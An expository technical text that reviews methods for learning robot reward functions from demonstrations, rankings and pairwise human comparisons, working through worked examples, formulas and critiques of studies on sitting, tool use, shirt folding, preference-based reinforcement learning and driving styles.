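The ranking inequalities are a special case of those in maximum margin planning, one of the methods that the taxi researchers used as a baseline. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed it to learn route costs for outdoor robots from example paths. For a demonstrated policy y* and every alternative policy y, they require

w · f(y*) + ζ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y).

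Here f(y) is the vector of expected feature counts, ζ is slack, and L(y) measures how far y departs from the demonstration. On a map, L might count the places a route visits that the teacher's route did not, so a route that strays further must score worse than the teacher's by a larger margin.

To get from this to the sitting study, suppose there is only one decision and nothing happens afterwards. A policy is then just a choice of configuration, and f(y) becomes φ(G). Let L be 0 for the observed configuration and 1 for every other. The condition becomes

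w · φ(G*) − w · φ(Gᵢ) ≥ 1 − ζ,

which is the sitting inequality, with ζ in place of ξᵢ². The transition probabilities have disappeared because there is no next state. Both methods minimise ½ w · w, so they give the same weights whenever some set of weights satisfies every inequality without slack.

When no weights satisfy every constraint, the two methods treat slack differently. Ratliff and colleagues allow one slack variable per demonstration, so only the strongest rival matters. The sitting study has one for each imagined configuration, so repeated rivals add up. Suppose the random generator puts ten bodies with the same features in the recliner instead of one. With λ still at 3, the weights on comfort and the view change from 1 and 1 to −1 and 0. The learned weights would imply that the person dislikes comfort, merely because the generator sampled one piece of furniture more often. The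 same could happen with a wide sofa, since random placements land on it more often than on a stool. With a single slack variable, ten copies have the same effect as one, and in this example the method returns zero weights, which is a reasonable response to contradictory evidence.

In each round of training, maximum margin planning also uses a planner to search for the policy that does best under the current weights plus L. The search therefore always includes the strongest alternative, which random sampling can miss even with 4,000 attempts.

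Ratliff and colleagues also claim less for their weights. They aim to reproduce behaviour and take no position on whether the teacher has a real reward function. In one experiment, their system learned from a single example path along a road to follow roads elsewhere on a satellite image, and from a path through the trees to stay under cover. Like the sitting study's weights, both sets of weights are useful to a robot but don't measure anyone's satisfaction.

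### Options the sitter may never have considered

The study's main weakness is that the researchers invented the rejected options. Nobody knows whether the person saw the recliner, or whether a colleague's coat was on it. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume, without saying so, that people consider everything available to them. In one of its examples, someone looks only at the first page of search results. The item they would like best may be on the second page, so picking one from the first page doesn't show that they prefer it to those they didn't see.

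The assumption does little harm for most of the 4,000 configurations, because a person who never thought of sitting upside down on a desk would almost certainly have rejected the idea. It matters for the few decent seats that were free, because these are the close alternatives that determine the weights. If the recliner were the only alternative to the chair, the method would again give comfort a weight of −1. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that, at worst, such errors push a robot towards the opposite of what the person wants.

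Joachims took more care over this when he introduced the ranking method. He inferred that a user who clicked on the third search result but not the second preferred the third, because a person reading down the page must have passed the second. If the user also clicked on the seventh, he ranked it above the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. He drew no conclusion about the eighth, which the user may not have reached. The sitting study uses his algorithm without this precaution.

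A similar rule for sitting might count only the empty seats that a person walked past or looked at. This would leave far fewer than 4,000 comparisons per room, so the researchers would need to record many more people. They still wouldn't know why someone passed up a seat, but each rejected seat would at least be one the person could have chosen.

### Choosing a tool

The group had used the same ranking a year earlier to learn what makes a good tool, and some of the rejected options were real objects. Zhu, Zhao and Zhu (2015), in *Understanding Tools*, recorded a person choosing one of ten objects to crack a nut. The program generated different ways of holding and swinging each object and calculated physical quantities such as mass, force and pressure. It then looked for the quantity that best explained the choice. If the person had wanted the most mass, for example, no rejected object should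 have been heavier than the one they picked. Force had the fewest violations of this kind, so the program selected it.

One recording was enough because the program only had to choose from a short list of quantities instead of fitting a full set of weights. Its answers resembled the judgements of 40 people, who thought force and momentum matter for cracking nuts and pressure matters for chopping wood.

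The researchers then had the program rank new objects for three other tasks and measured how well its rankings correlated with the average ranking by four people. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Task | Conventional tools | Household objects | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping wood | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Shovelling dirt | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
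| Painting a wall | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The program could do well with objects that look nothing like the usual tool, such as stones for chopping wood, but its performance was very uneven. Some of its errors came from working out how to use an object. When people supplied the best way to use each one, the correlations for chopping wood rose to 0.83 for conventional tools and 0.43 for household objects. The correlations for shovelling and painting did not change, so the errors there had another cause, perhaps that the program summarised the task with so few physical quantities.

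The person chose from ten objects in front of them, so it is reasonable to assume they rejected the other nine. But the program generated the alternative grips and swings, which the person may not have considered. *Understanding Tools* therefore has stronger evidence for why someone picked a hammer than for why they held it as they did.

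## Learning to fold a T-shirt by ranking states in video

A video of a chore shows the same object before and after the work, so the two states can be compared directly, whereas the sitting study needed invented examples of seats that people turned down. If someone starts with a flat T-shirt and stops when it is a neat rectangle, they presumably wanted the rectangle. Shukla and colleagues used this idea to teach a robot to fold T-shirts. Three years later Xie and colleagues, from the same group, developed a method that also scores the order of the steps, and argued that standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) cannot do this.

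### Why, how and what

Shukla and colleagues divide the task into three parts:

- The utility function explains why a person folds the shirt. The researchers learn it by aggregating people's preferences, and it represents the goal that the person in the video never states.
- Causal reasoning explains how to get there. For example, folding in the left sleeve turns a flat shirt into one with a sleeve across its chest. The robot gets its first causal knowledge from watching and adds to it from its own attempts.
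- Motion control determines what to move, meaning which of the robot's motors to run.

To fold a shirt, the robot looks for a state with high utility, then works out the sub-goals that lead to it and the movements for each one. Keeping the parts separate makes failures easier to diagnose, because an engineer can check whether the robot aimed for a bad fold, predicted the wrong effect or lost its grip.

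The robot learned from demonstrations with T-shirts, then proposed plans for folding garments it had never seen. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, so they claim only that the parts can work together, not that they do so reliably. They also distinguish the "external" utility of a folded shirt from the "internal" utility of a comfortable seat. External utility is easier to study because a camera can record the shirt directly, whereas the sitting study required simulating forces on the body.

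Shukla's thesis, *Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, applies the same framework to a chatbot that learns to conduct a dialogue from a few transcripts. It treats utility as essential for generalizing from so little data.

### Turning a video into a comparison

The folding system assumes that goal states have higher utility than initial states, and it learns by ranking pairs of states taken from images. In the simplest version, each video contributes one inequality:

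U(last frame) > U(first frame).

Shukla and Liu (2017), in *Cloth folding videos*, released 45 recordings that anyone can use to try this. A short program in notebook.community's *Ch 12* does so as a textbook exercise. It is much simpler than a full robot system, but it shows how the ranking works:

1. The program takes the first and last frames of each video and shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels.
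2. It passes each frame through VGG16, a neural network trained on photographs, and keeps 4,096 numbers that describe the image.
3. A small network with ten hidden units converts those numbers into a single score, the utility. Both frames go through the same network.
4. The program adjusts the network so that the last frame scores higher than the first. It trains on 33 videos and tests on the other 12.

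After one pass through the training videos, the program ordered 5 of the 12 test pairs correctly. After four passes it ordered 11 correctly, and from the fifth pass onwards it got all 12 right. The program prints a training loss of zero on every pass, which suggests a coding mistake, so the accuracy is the only useful figure.

Twelve pairs is a small test, since a function that ranks only 78% of pairs correctly would get all 12 right about once in 20 attempts. The pairs are also easy. If the shirts start out flat, a function that gives higher scores when the cloth covers less of the table would probably do just as well, but it would also give a high score to a shirt crumpled into a ball. The data contain no evidence against that function unless some video shows a crumpled shirt as a failure.

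The program also learns nothing directly about the middle of the task. A 50-frame video contains 1,225 pairs of frames, and the program uses one. It can still score a half-folded shirt, but the score depends on how much the image resembles the frames at either end of the video.

### Finding the steps in between

A robot that knows only the goal still has to find the steps. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2016) tried to extract those steps from video and speech in *Jointly Learning Grounded Task Structures from Language Instruction and Visual Demonstration*. Six people gave 45 demonstrations of folding a T-shirt, describing each step aloud as they did it.

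Whenever a hand gripped, moved and released the cloth, the program recorded a new state. It described the state with measurements such as the smallest rectangle enclosing the shirt. It then grouped similar states and arranged the changes between them in an And-Or graph. An And-node breaks an action into a sequence, such as folding the right sleeve and then the left. An Or-node lists alternative ways to do something and how often people used each.

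Liu and colleagues counted 18 distinct states in the videos, but the program produced more than 30 groups on average, so it often treated two views of the same state as different. These errors made it hard to recognise actions in new videos. The researchers measured performance with an F-score, which is 1 when a program finds every action and makes no false identifications. For actions with several steps, the F-score was 0.18 when the program relied on its best guess for each state, and rose to 0.75 when it considered the 20 best guesses and looked for a combination that made a plausible folding sequence.

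The same recognition errors could distort a utility function. If the program represents two views of one half-folded shirt differently, it can give them different scores, and the robot may then turn the shirt slightly to raise the score without folding it further. The rise in the F-score suggests that information about the usual order of steps can compensate for many recognition errors.

### A penalty that works in only one environment

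The computer scientist Michael Littman and his co-authors gave the example of a robot that must reach its goal without touching a bad state. Xie and colleagues calculate that the bad state's reward r must be below −0.16 when one transition has probability p = 0.1, and below −0.48 when p = 0.3.

Suppose IRL is given demonstrations only from the first environment. Rewards of −0.2 and −2 are both consistent with them, so the algorithm may choose −0.2. In the second environment, this penalty is too weak to stop the robot from breaking the rule.

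By those two thresholds, an engineer could avoid the problem by setting the penalty at −10. To see how a large penalty can fail, suppose the robot has a choice of two routes:

- The careful route passes through a safe square to the goal. With probability p, however, the robot slips into a pit on the first step and stays there, receiving r at every step.
- The shortcut crosses a puddle, where the robot receives r once, and then always reaches the goal.

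The pit and the puddle are both bad states. The rule favours the careful route, which avoids them with probability 1 − p, while the shortcut never does. With a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, a robot stuck in the pit collects r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r, and the expected returns are

careful route = 0.8(1 − p) + 5pr

shortcut = r + 0.8.

The careful route has the higher return if r(1 − 5p) < −0.8p. When p = 0.1, this means r < −0.16, the same threshold that Xie and colleagues give. When p = 0.3, 1 − 5p is negative, so the condition becomes r > 0.48. Their second threshold is −0.48, so the minus sign may be a mistake if they had a similar layout in mind.

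| p | r | Return of careful route | Return of shortcut | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Shortcut |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.22 | −0.20 | Careful |
| 0.3 | −1 | −0.94 | −0.20 | Shortcut |
| 0.3 | −10 | −14.44 | −9.20 | Shortcut |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.06 | 1.80 | Careful |

In this layout, no penalty, however large, works when p = 0.3. The careful route then averages 1.5 discounted steps in a bad state, compared with exactly one for the shortcut, so increasing the penalty favors the shortcut. The return adds up the bad steps, but the rule depends only on whether any occurred before the goal.

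An engineer can solve this by having the state record whether the robot has touched a bad state. The reward can then be 1 for reaching the goal without having touched one and 0 otherwise, which makes the careful route better for every p below 1. The example therefore counts against rewards that ignore history, but not against IRL with a suitably enlarged state. However, someone has to know in advance which part of the history to record.

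### Scoring the order with Kendall's τ

Xie and colleagues give each state s a score g(s) and then measure how well the scores agree with the order of the states in time. Their measure is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from statistics. For a sequence of m states,

τ = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ d(sⱼ, sₖ), summing over every pair in which sⱼ comes before sₖ.

Here d is +1 if the later state scores higher, −1 if it scores lower and 0 if the scores are equal. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so τ is the average of d over all pairs. It ranges from −1, when every later state scores lower, to 1, when every later state scores higher.

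Suppose a video shows three states with scores of 1, 3 and 2, in that order:

1. The second state scores higher than the first, which gives +1.
2. The third also scores higher than the first, which gives another +1.
3. The third scores lower than the second, which gives −1.

The total is 1 and there are three pairs, so τ = 1/3. Replacing the 3 with 300 doesn't change τ, which depends only on the order of the scores. The same change would raise an ordinary undiscounted return from 6 to 303.

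It is also possible to divide τ into a reward for each state:

R(sᵢ) = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ d(sⱼ, sᵢ), summing over every earlier state sⱼ.

In the example, the second state earns 1/3. The third earns 0, because it beats the first state but loses to the second. If the second state had scored 1.5, the third would have earned 2/3. The reward for arriving at a state thus depends on the states before it, which makes it non-Markovian. (One equation in the paper reverses the sign, which would reward a robot for making things worse. The definition of τ requires the sign used here.)

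### Matching order instead of averages

Maximum-entropy IRL, which the taxi researchers used, looks for the most evenly spread distribution over routes that matches the drivers' average feature counts. Xie and colleagues keep the entropy and replace the averages with τ. In simplified form, the constraint on the averages becomes

Σ P(ζ)τ(ζ) = t,

where ζ is a sequence of states and t is the target value of τ. The derivation then runs as it did for the taxi routes, with τ(ζ) in place of the feature counts and a single multiplier λ in place of the weights. It gives

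P(ζ) = exp(λτ(ζ)) / Z,

where Z adds up exp(λτ) over all sequences. As in the taxi model, the researchers multiply this by the transition probabilities when outcomes are uncertain. They set the target at 1, a perfect order, but allow a small tolerance. Without it, λ would have to be infinite, and any sequence with a single pair out of order would have a probability of zero.

Suppose someone always folds in the sleeves, then the sides, and then folds the shirt in half. A feature-matching model that counts only how often each fold occurs can't distinguish this order from the other five, because all six contain the same three folds, but a model based on τ can. If the scores rise with each fold in the demonstrated order and λ is 3, the τ-based model gives the following probabilities.

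| Pairs out of order | Number of such orders | τ | Probability of each, matching order | Probability of each, matching counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 76% | 17% |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | −1/3 | 1.4% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.2% | 17% |

The remaining problem is to find the scores. A small change in g usually leaves τ exactly where it was and occasionally makes it jump, so the algorithm can't simply follow a gradient. Xie and colleagues instead use a ranking support vector machine, like the one in the sitting study:

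1. The program searches for sequences that do well under its current scores. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many series of moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones.
2. It pairs up states from the demonstrations and asks for the later one to score higher.
3. It does the reverse for the sequences it generated itself, and asks for demonstrated states to score at least as high as generated ones.
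4. It fits new scores to all these pairs, with slack for the ones it cannot satisfy, and returns to step 1 until the scores settle.

The generated sequences act as rejected options. They are still imaginary, but the program searches for strong rivals, as maximum margin planning does, instead of placing bodies at random around a room.

The program also chooses the features that g depends on. Xie and colleagues build these features from general relations, such as whether edges are parallel, combined with terms like "all", "some", "the number of" and "the average". Such features can apply to any garment, however many edges it has, whereas "the left sleeve is parallel to the right sleeve" would not work for a towel. The program starts with the simplest features and adds the one that best separates the demonstrations from its own sequences. It moves on to more complex features when the gain becomes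 too small.

### A bad state, a ritual and some shirts

Xie and colleagues call their method maximum entropy inverse planning. Their first experiment used the bad-state example. Their method and maximum-entropy IRL both learned from demonstrations with p = 0.1 and then behaved perfectly in that environment. When the researchers raised p to 0.3, only their method still behaved perfectly. Its probability of reaching the goal without touching a bad state was 0.7, the highest possible.

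The advantage depends on p. The researchers found little difference between the methods when p was below 0.24, and neither learned anything meaningful when p was above 0.85. The pit and puddle example shows why a score based on order can also depend on the environment. Suppose the bad states score lowest, followed by the start, the safe square and the goal, and each run contains three states. A successful careful run has τ = 1, a run that ends in the pit has −2/3, and the shortcut has 1/3. When p = 0.3, the careful route averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5, which is still better than the shortcut. When p is above 0.4, the shortcut has the higher average. In this layout, scoring the order makes the preference less sensitive to changes in p, but the preference still depends on p.

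The second experiment used an imaginary ritual with three stages. A tribe's chief takes all the torches from the first stage, one or three pieces of bamboo from the second, and four pieces of clay from the third. A newcomer should learn to take all the torches, any amount of bamboo and exactly four pieces of clay, in that order. Each stage held five of each object in the demonstrations, and the researchers then increased this to six. Both methods learned the right quantity rules and applied them to the new numbers.

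When the environment forced the newcomer to visit the stages in sequence, both methods achieved a τ of 1. When the newcomer could visit them in any order, the new method still achieved about 0.96, averaged over 20 runs of the search, while maximum-entropy IRL failed to capture the sequence. Xie and colleagues see their method as mainly useful for tasks that people do in a certain order by convention, such as the parts of a wedding or the strokes of a written character, since a robot will follow an order dictated by physics anyway.

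This comparison is somewhat unfair to IRL, because the IRL reward could not represent the order of the stages. A version whose state recorded the stages already visited could have done so, and would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment shows that the new method can learn the order without an engineer having to anticipate that order matters.

The third experiment was folding clothes in a simulator. People drew a line across a picture of a shirt or sweater, following their own habits and idea of a good fold, and the simulator folded the smaller piece behind the larger one. The program learned from 15 of these demonstrations to fold garments whose outlines had different numbers of edges and corners.

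The evidence is much weaker than in the other two experiments. Xie and colleagues present only pictures of the folded garments, with no success rate and no comparison with IRL. Unlike a robot handling real cloth, the program had a perfect view of each garment and knew exactly what every fold would do. It also had too many possible folds to search, so it mostly considered ones similar to the demonstrators' folds. Some of its success may come from this shortlist rather than the utility function. The researchers could have checked this by running the search with the same shortlist but random scores in place of the utility function.

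### Is a later state always better?

The T-shirt system assumes only that the end of a video is better than the beginning. Scoring with τ assumes much more, because τ reaches 1 only if every state is better than all the states before it, which isn't true of many ordinary tasks.

Tidying a drawer is an example. Most people would prefer a tidy drawer to a messy one, and a messy drawer to having its contents all over the floor, so these states score 2, 1 and 0. People usually tidy a drawer by emptying it first, so the scores run 1, 0, 2 and τ is 1/3. An algorithm that tries to raise τ will change the scores until the emptied drawer ranks above the messy one.

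The new scores are a good guide to doing the job, but they describe what people want poorly because they measure progress. Progress matches preference only if people prefer a half-finished job to one nobody has started. The difference matters if someone interrupts the robot. With time for only one more step, the robot would tip everything onto the floor because doing so would raise its score.

Comparing only the first and last frames avoids this mistake because it leaves the emptied drawer unranked. The network will probably still give the emptied drawer a low score, since it looks more like a mess than a tidy drawer. The robot can then do the job if it looks two steps ahead and compares the final results, but not if it always moves to the highest-scoring next state, because it will never empty the drawer.

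Even when the scores match people's preferences, τ can be higher for the worse plan, because it ignores the size of each improvement. Nudging a few items around might raise the drawer's score from 1 to 1.1 and then to 1.2, which gives a τ of 1. Emptying and sorting the drawer has a τ of 1/3 but a much better result. Training can correct some of these errors, because the program lowers the scores of states in the plans it generates, but nothing corrects them once training is over and the robot is in a new room.

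Videos in which people correct their mistakes cause another problem. Suppose someone folds in a sleeve, notices a wrinkle, opens the sleeve out, folds it in again and finishes the shirt. The states are flat, sleeve in, flat, sleeve in, finished. "Flat" comes both before and after "sleeve in", so no scores can put every pair in order. The best possible scores put seven pairs in order and one out of order, and leave two tied, so τ is 0.6. A video of someone who left the wrinkle in would have a τ of 1, although they did a worse job.

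None of the three experiments by Xie and colleagues tests this kind of task. The correct path in the first has no setbacks, and nobody can visit a stage of the ritual twice. In the folding simulator nobody can undo a fold, so the demonstrators had to plan each fold with the final result in mind. These restrictions keep the demonstrations moving forward, so the assumption that later states are better looks safer than it would be in a home.

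The assumption also gives whoever edits the videos a lot of influence, because the last frame defines the goal. If a video keeps going while the person puts the shirt on, a shirt being worn will rank above a folded one. Newer reward models that estimate task progress from video rely on similar timing information.

A better test would start with a badly folded shirt, in a simulator that allowed unfolding. If all the demonstrations had started with a flat shirt, a flat shirt would probably get a lower learned score than a badly folded one. Unfolding would then reduce the score, even though the robot has to unfold the shirt before it can fold it properly.

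## Robots taught by comparisons, alone and with demonstrations

In the folding videos, the researchers assumed that a later frame was better than an earlier one. A robot doesn't need that assumption if it shows a person two short runs and asks which is better. The person has just watched both options, so nobody has to guess what they turned down. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, and people tire of answering. Much of the research is therefore about how to learn more from fewer answers.

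### From answers to a reward

Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards of two clips, each summed over the steps of the clip. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, with these sums as the utilities, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

The probability of a whole set of independent answers is the product of their probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

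loss = −Σ log P(chosen clip preferred), summing over all the answers.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup in two clips of three steps each. The current reward function assigns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the steps of clip A, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0 to those of clip B.

1. The totals are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B.
2. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%.
3. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47. If they pick B, it is −log 0.38 ≈ 0.97.
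4. Suppose they pick B. The derivative of the loss with respect to each step's reward is −0.62 for the steps in B and +0.62 for those in A. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore adds 0.062 to each reward in B and subtracts 0.062 from each one in A.
5. The totals become 0.81 and 0.69, and the predicted probability of B rises from 38% to 47%.

With a linear reward w·φ, and Φ for the feature totals of a clip, each answer changes the weights in the direction

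(1 − P) × (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This is the maximum-entropy gradient from the taxi study, observed counts minus expected counts, for a choice set of two. The sum over every possible route shrinks to two terms, so fitting the reward requires no model of what other actions would have led to.

### Simulated robots and 700 answers

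Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined this loss with neural networks. While a simulated robot practised to raise its predicted reward, a program sent pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice to a person to compare, and the reward network learned from the answers. People could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair.

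The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits the effect of a careless click. Without this assumption, if the better clip's total is higher by 10, picking the other one adds 10 to the loss. With it, the predicted probability of any answer never falls below 5%, so the same click adds only about 3.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had hand-written rewards, which they hid from the robots. With 700 human answers, the robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the hand-written rewards. Each answer took three to five seconds, so all 700 took about an hour. The researchers also generated answers automatically from the hidden rewards. With 1,400 of these, the robots did slightly better than ones trained on the hidden rewards, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to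 success.

Human answers ranged from half as efficient as generated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a walking robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The human results are less certain than the others because each task was run only once, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

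The researchers then used 900 of their own comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour. The main attraction of comparisons is that most people can recognise a good backflip, though few could steer such a robot through one or write a reward for it.

Two of the other tests matter for later work:

- When the researchers collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward was accurate only for the robot's early behaviour. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly.
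- The program normally chose pairs on which three separately trained reward networks disagreed. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

A robot also can't learn from comparisons about anything the people making them can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large motor forces from the original rewards because these forces aren't visible in a video.

### A demonstration as the first guess

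Few owners would answer 700 questions about each chore, and a physical robot practises far more slowly than a simulated one. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of questions to 15 in a study with a real robot arm. They assumed a linear reward with only a few features and began with a demonstration. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended the method, which both groups call DemPref.

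The robot keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible set of weights w. At first, all weight vectors of length at most 1 are equally likely. Two likelihoods then change the belief. For a demonstration ξ_D,

P(ξ_D | w) ∝ exp(β_D w·Φ(ξ_D)),

and for a choice of trajectory ξ₁ over ξ₂,

P(ξ₁ | w) = exp(β_R w·Φ(ξ₁)) / (exp(β_R w·Φ(ξ₁)) + exp(β_R w·Φ(ξ₂))).

The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its initial belief, multiplying it by the first expression for each demonstration and by the second for each answer. β_D and β_R set how much weight the robot gives to demonstrations and answers, respectively. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 and in effect set β_R to 1 in most of their experiments, so the robot treats demonstrations as very noisy evidence.

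DemPref simplifies the first likelihood by leaving out the maximum-entropy model's constant, 1/Z(w), which depends on the weights. This avoids summing over every possible trajectory, but it also makes a demonstration count in favour of any feature it has a lot of, even if all the alternatives had more. Suppose someone wants the arm to stay low, and the lowest path available averages 20 cm above the table. If the feature is height in centimetres, demonstrating that path makes it more probable, under DemPref's belief, that the person likes height. An engineer can prevent this by measuring height relative to a typical path, and the small β_D limits the effect.

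### Choosing the next question

Palan and colleagues chose questions by "volume removal". The robot looks for the pair of trajectories whose answer should eliminate as much of the belief as possible, whichever way the person answers:

maximise the smaller of E[1 − P(ξ₁ | w)] and E[1 − P(ξ₂ | w)], averaging over the belief.

This is highest when the robot gives each answer a probability of 50%. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the person the same trajectory twice achieves the highest possible score, although the answer would teach the robot nothing. In practice the rule often produces pairs that people can barely tell apart. They replace it with information gain:

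gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a person caring mostly about speed and mostly about staying clear of an obstacle. Question A shows two almost identical paths. Question B shows a fast path close to the obstacle and a slow path well away from it. In question B, someone who cares mostly about speed would choose the fast path 95% of the time, and someone who cares mostly about staying clear would choose it 5% of the time.

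| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of each answer | 50% | 50% |
| Volume-removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

If a demonstration has made it 80% likely that the person cares mostly about speed, question B is expected to provide only 0.49 bits of information. Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and have the robot stop asking when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 bits, the robot would ask question B before the demonstration but not after it.

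They also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen it can choose better questions. The proof is convincing for a single question. For a series, it assumes that picking the best question each time produces the best series, which the researchers acknowledge elsewhere is not guaranteed. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

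### Fewer questions, and a better robot arm

In simulation, the researchers know the true weights and can measure how closely the learned ones point in the same direction. Palan and colleagues compared learning from questions alone with starting from one demonstration. After a demonstration and 10 questions, the weights were as accurate as they were after this many questions without a demonstration:

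- 30 for driving on a motorway
- 35 for landing a spacecraft
- 20 for reaching with a robot arm

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft, but for driving they were better only during the first ten questions, and for the arm they were worse. The researchers attribute the arm result to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for it, since several poor ones concentrate the belief around the wrong weights. The demonstrations came from a planning program that knew the true weights, so a person's might have been even worse.

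People can also give more than one bit of information per question. In the same simulations, the robot learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five. Bıyık (2022) adds "scaled" comparisons in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one option.

Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. The gripper had to get as close as possible to a goal, avoid a block and stay low. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. These amounts of data had given similar accuracy in simulation. The researchers tested the learned rewards in a layout not used for training.

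Participants thought the robot trained with questions did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned too large a penalty for being near the block, and in one test layout the block was closer to the robot.

Participants steered the arm from a keyboard, and many found this difficult, so IRL had poor demonstrations to learn from. Better controls or more varied training layouts might have narrowed the gap between IRL and the question-based system. Participants didn't find the question-based system easier to use, and several complained that it took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

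Those questions came from volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues later gave people 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in a mixed order and without saying which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, including one with the real arm. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behaviour. Drawing on later work, the researchers note that easy questions may give people the impression that the robot has learned less than it has.

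### Drivers who want a more cautious car

Even a skilful demonstration can mislead a robot if people want it to behave differently from how they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers. The car then drove in four styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Participants did not know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

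Overall, participants preferred a driving style significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012), as judged by measures such as the distance to the car in front. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. But the difference in defensiveness was significant on only two tasks, and on another, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own.

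Participants did not realise that they preferred a driving style different from their own. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. Asking people whether a car should drive as they do would therefore also give a misleading answer.

IRL applied to these people's driving could at best recover what they value as drivers, and more demonstrations would make the robot more confident in the wrong reward for a passenger. Suppose one demonstration makes an aggressive reward nine times as likely as a cautious one. If each answer in favour of caution is 73% likely under the cautious reward and 27% likely under the aggressive one, three such answers are enough to make the cautious reward more likely. After three equally misleading demonstrations, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the aggressive reward, and reversing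 them takes seven answers. This is a reason to keep β_D low and use few demonstrations in DemPref.

The study was small, the simulator did not reproduce the feeling of motion, and participants could choose among only four styles. The results support the claim that driving and riding preferences differ, but they can't show exactly how cautious a car people want.

### Improving the robot's own proposal

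Some feedback falls between a demonstration and a comparison. In Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, the robot proposes a trajectory and the user only has to make it slightly better. The user can do this by going through a ranked list and clicking on the first trajectory that beats the top one, or by taking hold of the arm and moving it at a single point along the path. The robot then updates its weights:

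w ← w + φ(improved) − φ(proposed).

This resembles the gradient for comparisons but lacks the factor 1 − P, so the size of the change doesn't depend on how surprising the feedback was.

The method doesn't assume that users know the best trajectory. Let s* be the user's true score, y the proposal, ȳ the improved version and y* the best trajectory available. Jain and colleagues assume that, on average over the user's choices,

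s*(ȳ) ≥ s*(y) + α(s*(y*) − s*(y)) − ξ,

where α is between 0 and 1 and ξ is slack for feedback that falls short. For example, if the proposal scores 4 and the best possible score is 10, then α = 0.1 requires an improvement to at least 4.6. If the user only reaches 4.2, ξ is 0.4. With α = 1 and no slack, the user would have to supply the best trajectory every time.

Regret is the average amount by which the robot's proposals fall short of the best ones. After T rounds, the expected regret is at most of order

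1/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ, summing over the T rounds.

The first term shrinks at the same rate, 1/√T, as it would with perfect demonstrations. Weak feedback still slows learning, since reducing α from 1 to 0.1 makes this term take 100 times as many rounds to reach the same level. The second term goes to zero only if the average shortfall does, so a user who keeps making the trajectory worse can prevent the robot from learning, however many corrections they give.

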